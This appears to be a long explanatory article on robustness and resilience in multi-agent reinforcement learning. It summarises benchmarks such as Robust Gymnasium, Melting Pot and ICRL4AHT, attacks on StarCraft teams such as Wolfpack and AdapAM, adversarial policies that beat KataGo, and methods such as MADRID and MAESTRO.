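$$\text{Robustness}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u}\bigl[J(\pi,u)\bigr]$$

Here $u$ is a disturbance drawn at random from a set, and $J(\pi,u)$ is the team's expected return under it. Resilience is the return after the disturbance ends. To measure it, the researchers start a new episode from the state $s_u$ in which the disturbance left the team, and leave the team alone from then on:

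$$\text{Resilience}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u,\,s_u}\bigl[V^{\pi}(s_u)\bigr]$$

$V^{\pi}(s_u)$ is the team's expected return from $s_u$ onwards with no further disturbance.

If an earthquake hits a power grid, robustness is how much of the supply continues during the earthquake, and resilience is how well the grid recovers afterwards.

The robustness formula averages over disturbances, so it is closer to the objective of domain randomisation than to the max-min objective. The environment test instead reports the worst of 50 runs, with conditions drawn at random from a range. This only estimates the worst case, since 50 draws have a 60 per cent chance of missing a condition that makes up 1 per cent of the range. The test also varies some quantities that affect the scoring, such as the reward for rotating an object, so a lower return doesn't necessarily mean that the team did worse.

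A team can be resilient without being robust. In one drone task, an attacker slightly falsified the observations of two drones that had to hover at separate targets. The drones reached roughly the right places but kept drifting away, so the team was not robust. It was resilient, however, because the drones flew to their targets normally once the false readings stopped.

In the other task, two drones had to reach a shared target, and the disturbance added more and larger obstacles. The drones still reached the target, with minor collisions. But when they restarted close to the target with no disturbance, one accelerated too hard and overshot, and both then struggled to hold their position. In training, they had always started further away.

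The two measures aren't fully independent, because a team that copes better during a disturbance may also begin its recovery from a better position.

### Mild and severe disturbances

For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated how closely a team's undisturbed return predicted its robustness and resilience. Under mild disturbances, the teams that cooperated best in ordinary conditions also tended to be the most robust and resilient. This link weakened as the disturbance did more damage, in a nearly linear trend with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. Under severe disturbances, robustness and resilience were also only weakly related to each other.

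A well-trained team may therefore be enough for designers who expect only slight sensor noise. But the correlation between cooperation and robustness under mild disturbances may come partly from teams that had barely learned their task. A bad training setting can produce a team that fails with or without noise, and including such teams creates a correlation even if better cooperation gives competent teams no extra protection.

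None of the three algorithms was clearly the most robust overall. MADDPG did better when actions were wrong, and MAPPO and HAPPO did better when observations were wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG benefits from the random noise it adds to actions throughout training, while the other two act less randomly as they learn. They think MAPPO and HAPPO handle wrong observations better because their value network uses information from the whole team. That can't be the full explanation, since MADDPG has such a network too.

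### One test is a poor guide to another

A team's score under one kind of false observation predicted its score under another kind fairly well, but predicted much less well how it would handle wrong actions or a changed environment. Scores with every agent slightly disturbed were also a poor predictor of scores with one agent disturbed more strongly. The paper calls these pairs uncorrelated, though its statistical tests show only that their correlations were significantly lower.

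These teams had no robust training, so the result applies to protection they acquired incidentally. Protection from robust training may carry over better, as it sometimes did in *RobustRLlib*'s tests of single agents. Li and colleagues give two examples where it didn't. Their earlier Bayesian method protected teams against bad actions but left them vulnerable to false observations. M3DDPG, which trains each agent against small changes in all the others' actions, failed when one agent's actions changed a lot.

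Which of two teams is more robust can depend on what goes wrong. Suppose two teams of delivery robots perform equally well on a normal day, but one keeps a robot in reserve and the other has no reserve but drives more steadily. The first team loses less if a robot breaks down, while the second does better if every robot's position sensor becomes slightly inaccurate, because a reserve robot is of little use then.

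### Training settings

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a single training setting affected performance more than switching algorithms did. The table lists settings that had a clear average effect across the tasks when changed alone.

| Setting | What it does | Effect on all three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the best version saved during training, not the last | Better |
| Faster critic | Updates the value network faster than the policy | Better |
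| Leaky ReLU | Keeps network units from getting stuck at zero | Better |
| More exploration (MAPPO and HAPPO) | Rewards more random actions | Better |
| GAE | Combines rewards and predictions to judge each action | Worse |
| PopArt | Rescales the returns that the value network predicts | Worse |
| Parameter sharing | Uses one policy network for all agents | Worse |

The last three are common in standard software. Their effects depend heavily on the task, as Li and colleagues confirmed on older benchmarks without disturbance. In a half-cheetah with a separate agent for each of its six joints, MAPPO's return was 19,273, but it fell to 6,629 without GAE and rose to 28,280 without parameter sharing. In a small StarCraft battle, GAE hardly mattered, but switching off parameter sharing cut the reward from 18.6 to 11.6.

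On average, the best combination of settings for each task raised the undisturbed return by 52.6 per cent, robustness by 34.8 per cent and resilience by 60.3 per cent. The same settings also helped ERNIE, a robust training method that penalises agents for reacting strongly to small disturbances, raising the three measures by 89.4, 65.8 and 83.0 per cent respectively.

Gains in practice will probably be smaller than these, because the researchers chose the settings by their combined score on the same three measures. Early stopping also selects the version with the highest combined score, so it can't score lower than the last version. A designer who doesn't know which disturbances a team will meet can't choose so well. The benefits of some settings, including Leaky ReLU and switching off GAE, also didn't carry over when the settings were combined.

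Percentages can exaggerate too. Li and colleagues report that a single setting could change robustness by as much as 1,123 per cent, but they measure the change relative to what the default team gained from training. Suppose that under attack an untrained team scores 10, the default team 12 and a team with a new setting 34. The default team gained 2 points and the new setting adds another 22, an improvement of 1,100 per cent.

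### Is there a fixed trade-off?

Better settings raised both robustness and ordinary performance, so a gain in one doesn't always require a loss in the other. Both could rise because the default teams had room to improve. In the opening delivery example, a policy that returned 80, 50 and 10 in the three scenarios could improve in all of them by changing to Mixed, which returns 90, 70 and 30. Only then would the designers have to choose between Mixed, Fast and Careful, each of which is best by some measure.

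*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) reports several cases where robust training raised a team's scores even in the undisturbed training environment. It suggests that allowing for uncertainty reduces the errors agents make when each sees only part of the situation and acts separately. These gains are evidence that ordinary training had not reached the highest possible return in that environment.

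Tuning only for undisturbed cooperation can also make a team much less robust and resilient, as it did in one example from Li and colleagues. Designers can't know whether robustness will reduce routine performance until they have compared well-tuned versions of both kinds of training.

### Robust Gymnasium

*Robust Gymnasium* lets researchers build such comparisons from standard parts. They pick one of its tasks and choose to disturb the observations, actions, rewards or environment. The disturbance can be random, adversarial or a lasting change in the robot or its surroundings. It can occur at every step, at intervals or once per episode, and during training, testing or both.

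An adversary can be a large language model that is given a description of the task and generates false observations. In a test on a single simulated ant, Gu and colleagues found that these observations did more harm than random noise, and that attacking every 100 steps did more harm than attacking every 500.

In twelve of the tasks, each agent in a team controls some of the joints of one robot. Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms, MAPPO and IPPO, on one of these tasks, a half-cheetah with two agents that control three joints each. In IPPO, each agent learns independently. Random noise in both agents' observations, actions or rewards lowered the returns of both algorithms. When the noise affected only part of the team, MAPPO's return fell less.

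This is limited evidence about teams. Both agents control the same body, and disturbing part of a two-agent team presumably means disturbing one agent. The noise was also present during training, so the agents could adapt to it. In tests on a single half-cheetah, Gu and colleagues found that returns fell especially quickly when noise appeared only after training.

### Attacks that choose their victims

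Random noise can be a very weak test of robustness. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared it with an attack that searches at every step for the agents whose mistakes would hurt the team most, then falsifies what those agents observe to cause the mistakes. They tested both in StarCraft battles on teams trained with QMIX, a standard algorithm that combines the agents' separate value estimates into one for the team.

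In a battle with eight units of two types, the team won 90 per cent of the time without disturbance and 94 per cent with random noise in one or two units' observations. The targeted attack cut the win rate to 32 per cent with one victim and to zero with two. An attacker trained by the ATLA method, which had worked well against single agents, did little damage. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the number of possible false observations, which grows exponentially with the size of the team.

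Two attacks from 2025 are harder still. The Wolfpack attack exploits the way teammates help each other. It works as follows:

1. Use a learned model of the battle to predict when an attack would lower the team's value most.
2. At that moment, force one randomly chosen agent to take the most damaging action.
3. Estimate which teammates would change their behaviour most in response.
4. Force those teammates to take damaging actions for the next few steps, so that they can't help.

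*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares the Wolfpack attack with random attacks and with EGA, the varied single-agent attacks from ROMANCE. The table gives average win rates over six StarCraft battles. RAP is a version of RARL with several adversaries, and WALL trains a team against the Wolfpack attack.

| Training method | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
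|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no robust training | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attacks | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| RARL | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| RAP | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| ERNIE | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

WALL leads in every column, but its lead is about 6 points against the two older attacks and 30 against its own attack, Wolfpack. Among the other methods, ROMANCE does best against EGA, the attack it trained on, but training on simple random attacks works better than ROMANCE against Wolfpack.

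The Wolfpack attack also alters more actions than an attack on one agent at a time. In one battle with eight marines, it hits one agent for one step and then three others for up to three steps each, which alters up to 10 actions in four steps. An attack on one agent at a time could alter only 4. Wolfpack's timing and choice of follow-up victims also contribute to the damage, since versions that chose these at random did less harm.

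### An attack that adapts at every step

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdapAM, an attack that is harder to notice. AdapAM disturbs only one agent at a time, but it can pick a different one at every step. One network chooses the victim and the harmful action. AdapAM then uses copies of the agents, trained to imitate their behaviour, to find a small false observation that would cause this action. It therefore doesn't need access to the agents' real networks, but it needs control over their actions while it learns which agent to attack.

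Chen and colleagues tested it on ordinary QMIX teams and on robust teams trained with ROMANCE. The table gives win rates in three of their StarCraft battles, with attacks at every step. The last two columns show results for older attacks, for comparison.

| Battle and team | No attack | AdapAM | Random noise in every agent | One fixed victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 marines, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 6% | 32% |
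| 8 marines, robust | 94% | 0% | 10% | 37% |
| 27 marines against 30, ordinary | 94% | 28% | 23% | 47% |
| 27 marines against 30, robust | 84% | 29% | 25% | 45% |
| Bane against bane, ordinary | 100% | 22% | 16% | 43% |
| Bane against bane, robust | 90% | 24% | 21% | 38% |

In the battle with eight marines, AdapAM did more damage than random noise added to every agent's observations. In the two largest battles, the noise did more damage. The noise was between two and three times as large as AdapAM's changes in all three battles, so the comparison isn't equal.

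Robust training hardly helped against AdapAM in the battle with 27 marines, where it raised the win rate under attack by 1 point and lowered the undisturbed win rate by 10. In the Wolfpack comparison, ROMANCE lowered the win rate without attack by less than 2 points and raised it against EGA by about 18. ROMANCE prepares a team for a limited number of bad actions per episode, whereas AdapAM falsified observations at every step.

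### What decides the ranking

A test that is too easy or too hard can hide the differences between methods. *SIGMA* (2026) found that several methods did about equally well in StarCraft with little or no noise in the observations, and that the gaps between them widened as the noise increased. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that its method, LEICA, was clearly ahead of MAPPO when 10 or 20 per cent of the team's actions were random. But at 40 per cent, in conditions familiar from training, LEICA won 30.1 per cent of the time and MAPPO 29.4.

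The number of disturbed agents can matter more than the size of each disturbance. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied both in tests where agents had to earn reward while limiting a safety cost. Slightly larger disturbances made little difference, but the safety cost rose visibly when the number of compromised agents increased from one to three. In one test, the reward stayed fairly stable across disturbance sizes, so ranking by reward alone could miss a loss of safety.

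Two attacks with the same total budget can also test different abilities. Against a team of eight, an attacker limited to 40 bad actions can disable one agent for 40 steps or the whole team for five. Teammates may be able to cover for one disabled agent, but not when the whole team is disabled.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (2026) studied attacks on the messages agents send each other. Even when only one agent was affected, choosing the victim, the moment and the message to alter made these attacks much more effective, including against teams that earlier attacks hadn't harmed.

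## How well do agents cope with partners and opponents they did not train with?

A delivery robot that works well with its own fleet may block a doorway when it meets a robot from another firm. This can happen because the two robots have learned different habits, even if neither is faulty or under attack. Researchers test for this by keeping some partners or opponents out of training and introducing them afterwards. Agents often do worse with these unfamiliar partners and opponents, and an opponent trained to beat a particular agent can reduce its performance even further.

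### Why practice with copies isn't enough

Many agents learn by self-play with copies of themselves, as the Apple driving policy did. Suppose two robots meet in a narrow alley. They can pass if both keep left or both keep right, but otherwise they block each other. Self-play soon settles on one side, say the left, and every meeting between copies then goes well. The robot never discovers that keeping right would have worked equally well, so it keeps left even when the robot coming towards it keeps right, and they block each other every time. It could pass both kinds of robot if it slowed down to see which side the other chose, but in self-play slowing down only wastes time.

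In theory, self-play is safer in two-player zero-sum games, because each copy gains by exploiting the other's mistakes. An idealised version converges to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. In practice, a program learns to correct only the mistakes that its copies exploit. If it misjudges an unusual kind of position, its copies misjudge it too, and training may not reward them for steering the game there.

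### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, built a set of tests that keeps the surroundings familiar and changes the other players. Agents can train in each game for as long as their designers like. In two types of test scenario, the agents being tested, called focal players, share the game with bots that took no part in their training. In "visitor" scenarios the bots outnumber the focal players, who may have to pick up the bots' customs. In "resident" scenarios the focal players outnumber the bots. A third type has no bots and fills every place with copies of one agent, to test what happens when everyone behaves that way.

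The score rescales the focal players' average return, much as *RobustRLlib*'s does, so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained directly on the test scenario with the same bots. The exploiter's return shows roughly what was achievable, so a low score is similar to high regret.

The 2021 version had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. In two of the coordination games, some agents trained to maximise the whole group's reward did roughly as well in training as agents trained on their own reward, but scored much closer to random in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so bots that didn't cooperate could exploit them. However, in a game where somebody has to clean a river before anyone's berries will grow, only agents trained on group reward did significantly better than random.

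*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the tests to over 50 games and 250 scenarios, and some of its results show how scores can mislead. In one cooking scenario, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them. In a coin-collecting game, agents that had never learned to cooperate got high scores because the random agent did so badly. For example, if the random agent's return of −200 is scaled to 0 and the best agent's return of 50 is scaled to 1, an agent with a return of 0 gets a score of 0.8.

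The simplest of the three main algorithms also went from last in the 2021 version to first in the 2022 version. Agapiou and colleagues think this was mostly because they had added PopArt, which rescales returns. In the large study by Li, Mao and colleagues, PopArt made cooperative teams worse on average.

A later contest drew 23 teams, whose entries faced 51 held-out scenarios. The organisers labelled each scenario with the social skills it required, such as reciprocity or following a convention. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined whether the top entries were good at cooperating. They used the labels and scores to estimate how likely each entry was to have each skill, and how well it did when a scenario required none.

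The high-scoring entries outperformed the others mainly in scenarios that required no social skill. Some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and at following conventions, and the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to particular games. The evidence about any single skill is weak, because the labels were sparse and the analysis kept only 7 of the 16. Even so, the results suggest that an entry can get a high average score with held-out partners largely from scenarios in which the partners hardly matter.

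Some results from Melting Pot's games don't involve unfamiliar partners or opponents. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trained and tested its agents on the original games and did not use the held-out scenarios.

### Cooking with strangers

In Overcooked tests, two cooks work in a small kitchen and share a reward for delivering the right dishes. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested several methods with the same 12 partners, each with its own preferences, in a kitchen where the agent could see only a small area around itself. Its own method, which predicts what the partner intends to do, came first both there and in a Melting Pot mining game with three bots kept out of training.

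An agent may score poorly with a partner it did not train with because it misunderstands what the partner is doing, or because the partner has led it into a situation it has never seen. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier criticism that standard tests do not separate these two causes.

The ICRL4AHT benchmark tests whether an agent can work out how a new partner behaves while cooking with it. The agents are sequence models that choose each action based on a record of recent play, without updating their parameters. Algorithm Distillation (AD) trains the model on records of other agents improving with practice, in the hope that it will learn to improve in the same way. Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) trains the model to predict what an expert would do, given a sample of play.

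ICRL4AHT tests agents with a type of partner they did not meet in training. Its 80 training partners all learned by reinforcement learning, while the test partners follow hand-written rules. The test partners come in four families, from H1, which gets very little done alone, to H4, which can cook and deliver without help. In most of the situations the researchers sampled, the two types of partner chose different actions. One set of tests uses familiar kitchens, and the other uses new ones.

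The table gives average returns, along with the lowest results in the familiar kitchens. Correct deliveries earn points and wrong ones lose them.

| Agent | Average, familiar kitchens | Lowest average with one family | Lowest score, one family in one kitchen | Average, new kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 8.1 | −3.5 | −18.0 | 2.6 |
| DPT | 7.4 | −3.7 | −23.4 | 6.9 |
| Random actions | 7.4 | −1.1 | −5.0 | 8.0 |

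DPT had the same average as the random agent in familiar kitchens, but its lowest score was much worse. Much of every agent's average came from playing with the H4 family of partners. In four of the six familiar kitchens, AD and DPT both scored 40 with H4 partners, but the random agent scored between 35 and 40, so the partners must have done most of the work. In the kitchen with the lowest scores, the random agent scored 0 with every family, while AD and DPT lost points with all of them. Jing and colleagues conclude that the trained agents were getting in their partners' way.

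Returns stayed almost flat over 100 episodes, which suggests that the agents learned little about their partners during play. Giving the models a longer record of play, more parameters or their partner's exact actions helped only a little or inconsistently. Another model, trained to maximise reward rather than to predict actions, averaged 8.3 in familiar kitchens and 3.4 in new ones. AD and DPT did somewhat better with new partners of the type they had trained with, but still barely improved during play, so the change in partner type explains only part of the failure.

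ICRL4AHT reports raw returns and has no equivalent of Melting Pot's exploiter. So when an agent scores 0 with H1, readers can't tell whether a better agent could have earned anything with such an unhelpful partner.

### Searching a football agent for mistakes

A fixed set of partners tests an agent only against the behaviour that the designers included. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for situations where a strong agent makes mistakes, and applies it to TiZero, an agent trained to play a football video game.

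MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells. It keeps an archive with one slot for each combination of a cell and a reference policy, which is another football agent used for comparison. The search repeats these steps:

1. Take a stored situation and alter it slightly.
2. Play on from there and estimate TiZero's regret by comparison with the reference policy.
3. Find the slot that matches the new position of the ball, and store the situation there if its regret is higher than that of the one already in the slot.

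The slots keep the archive from filling with many versions of one mistake. Using regret excludes hopeless positions, as it does unsolvable mazes. If a reference policy does better than TiZero from the same position, even if it is the weaker player overall, TiZero has made an avoidable error. But the search will miss any error that TiZero shares with all the reference policies.

One weakness MADRID exposed in TiZero is its handling of the offside rule, which penalises a team for passing to a player who is too far forward. Such errors can go unnoticed in match results if TiZero seldom reaches the positions where they occur. For the same reason, high regret in the archive doesn't measure how often an error would make TiZero lose a match.

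### Beating superhuman Go programs

MADRID changes the situation an agent starts from. Researchers can also keep the normal starting position and train an opponent to beat the agent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. (This is not the Wang who proved the bounds for robust Markov games.) The team froze KataGo and trained an attacker on games against it. The attacker could query KataGo's network, but in the game it could only make legal moves.

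The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A hand-written rule stopped it completely, and it lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. The researchers then trained a second attacker against that version, which also beat the original program:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Second attacker's win rate against the original KataGo |
|---|---|
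| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move.

Training the second attacker took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because the program misjudges certain ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before losing the group. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from the game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

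High average strength doesn't rule out a loss like this. A program that wins 99.9 per cent of its games against a mixture of opponents could still lose every game to an opponent that accounts for one game in a thousand. The average puts no limit on how often the program could lose to an opponent outside the mixture.

The attack was also much less effective against programs it hadn't trained against. The second attacker won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Both programs were still vulnerable, though, and people have since beaten them with attacks of the same kind.

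### Did later defences hold?

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 per cent of games started from positions that featured the attack. The second attacker then lost all 50 games against a newer version that searched 32 positions per move. After more training, the attacker won 47 per cent of games against the same version when that version searched 4,096 positions per move.

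Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. In the first, KataGo continued training on such positions. In the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table gives the attackers' win rates.

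| Defence | Earlier attackers | New attacker | Positions searched against the new attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | 0% | 65% | 4,096 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

None of the defences reliably stopped newly trained attackers. After further practice, KataGo's May 2024 version still lost 56 per cent of games to another new attacker, even when searching 65,536 positions per move. The December 2023 version lost 91 per cent of games to a different kind of attack, though it was searching only 512 positions per move.

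The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Training this attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computation that went into the defended program. During the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limits how many attacks a program can practise against.

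Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the original one. People find the variations about equally easy to deal with, but the programs learned to resist the ones they had seen without learning a general defence. The transformer's results suggest that KataGo's type of network isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead, because an opponent that shares a program's blind spots doesn't expose them. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents.

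Researchers had expected Go to be a favourable case for robust training because it is a zero-sum game with a narrow range of possible attacks, and the game does not force a program to play worse against ordinary opponents in order to resist hostile ones. Self-play agents in other games have weaknesses similar to those of Go programs. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) trained an adversary to remove some of an agent's actions. In a family of small poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a simple version to 4.8 times in a more complex one.

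### Choosing opponents and environments together

Samvelyan also describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player zero-sum games that varies both the opponent and the environment during training. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each one, a store of environments where the student (the agent in training) had high regret against that opponent. The student then trains on the opponent-environment pairs with high regret.

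The environment and the opponent have to be chosen together because an environment may be difficult only against a certain opponent. The table shows a student's regret in a made-up case.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4.3 |
| Opponent B | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | |

A method that picks the opponent and the environment separately, each by its average regret, would choose opponent A in environment 3. The student's regret for that pairing is only 1, so it has little left to learn from it. MAESTRO would choose opponent B in the same environment, against which the student's regret is 9.

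As training went on, MAESTRO's laser-tag levels gained more walls, and the student and its opponent engaged each other more. Its car-racing tracks developed more sharp turns. MAESTRO can choose only from the opponents in its population, so the student can keep a weakness that none of them exploits, as KataGo did.

### Three scores for one agent

Suppose researchers test two agents against the same four strangers, then train a new opponent against each agent. These scores are made up:

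| Agent | Scores against four strangers | Average | Lowest | Against its own trained opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95, 92, 90, 83 | 90 | 83 | 5 |
| Second | 80, 78, 76, 74 | 77 | 74 | 60 |

The first agent does better against every stranger, so both its average and its minimum are higher. It is also far easier to exploit. Designers should therefore choose it if they expect only ordinary strangers, but choose the second if they expect someone to study the agent for weaknesses.

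An agent's lowest score across unfamiliar partners or opponents depends on how many the test includes, because adding one can lower the minimum but never raise it. Minimums from tests with 4 partners and with 51 scenarios therefore aren't comparable. When each score averages only a few episodes, the lowest of many scores is also probably below the agent's true average with that partner, because of chance. Recalculating the score from new episodes with the same partner corrects for this.

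An agent usually scores lowest against an opponent trained to beat it, but that opponent, like any learned adversary, can miss the worst case. If the agent scores even lower with an unfamiliar partner or opponent, it is safer to report that score.

The closest real example is KataGo after the nine rounds of attack and defence. It lost only a few per cent of games to the earlier attackers, so both its average and its lowest score against them were high, but they weren't strangers because it had trained against them. At 512 positions per move, a new attacker reduced its win rate to 19 per cent. ICRL4AHT reports average and lowest scores, which for DPT were 7.4 and −23.4, but no score against an agent trained specifically against it. Samvelyan tested MAESTRO's student against specialists, each trained on the single level or track used in its test. The specialists had learned to do well there,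 not to beat this particular student, so they count as strangers rather than as opponents trained against it.

The third score needs adjusting for cooperative tasks, since a partner trained to do harm could refuse to cook. Researchers can limit how often the partner may misbehave, as ROMANCE does, or measure regret against the best return that any agent could earn with the same partner. Melting Pot uses exploiters to estimate that return.
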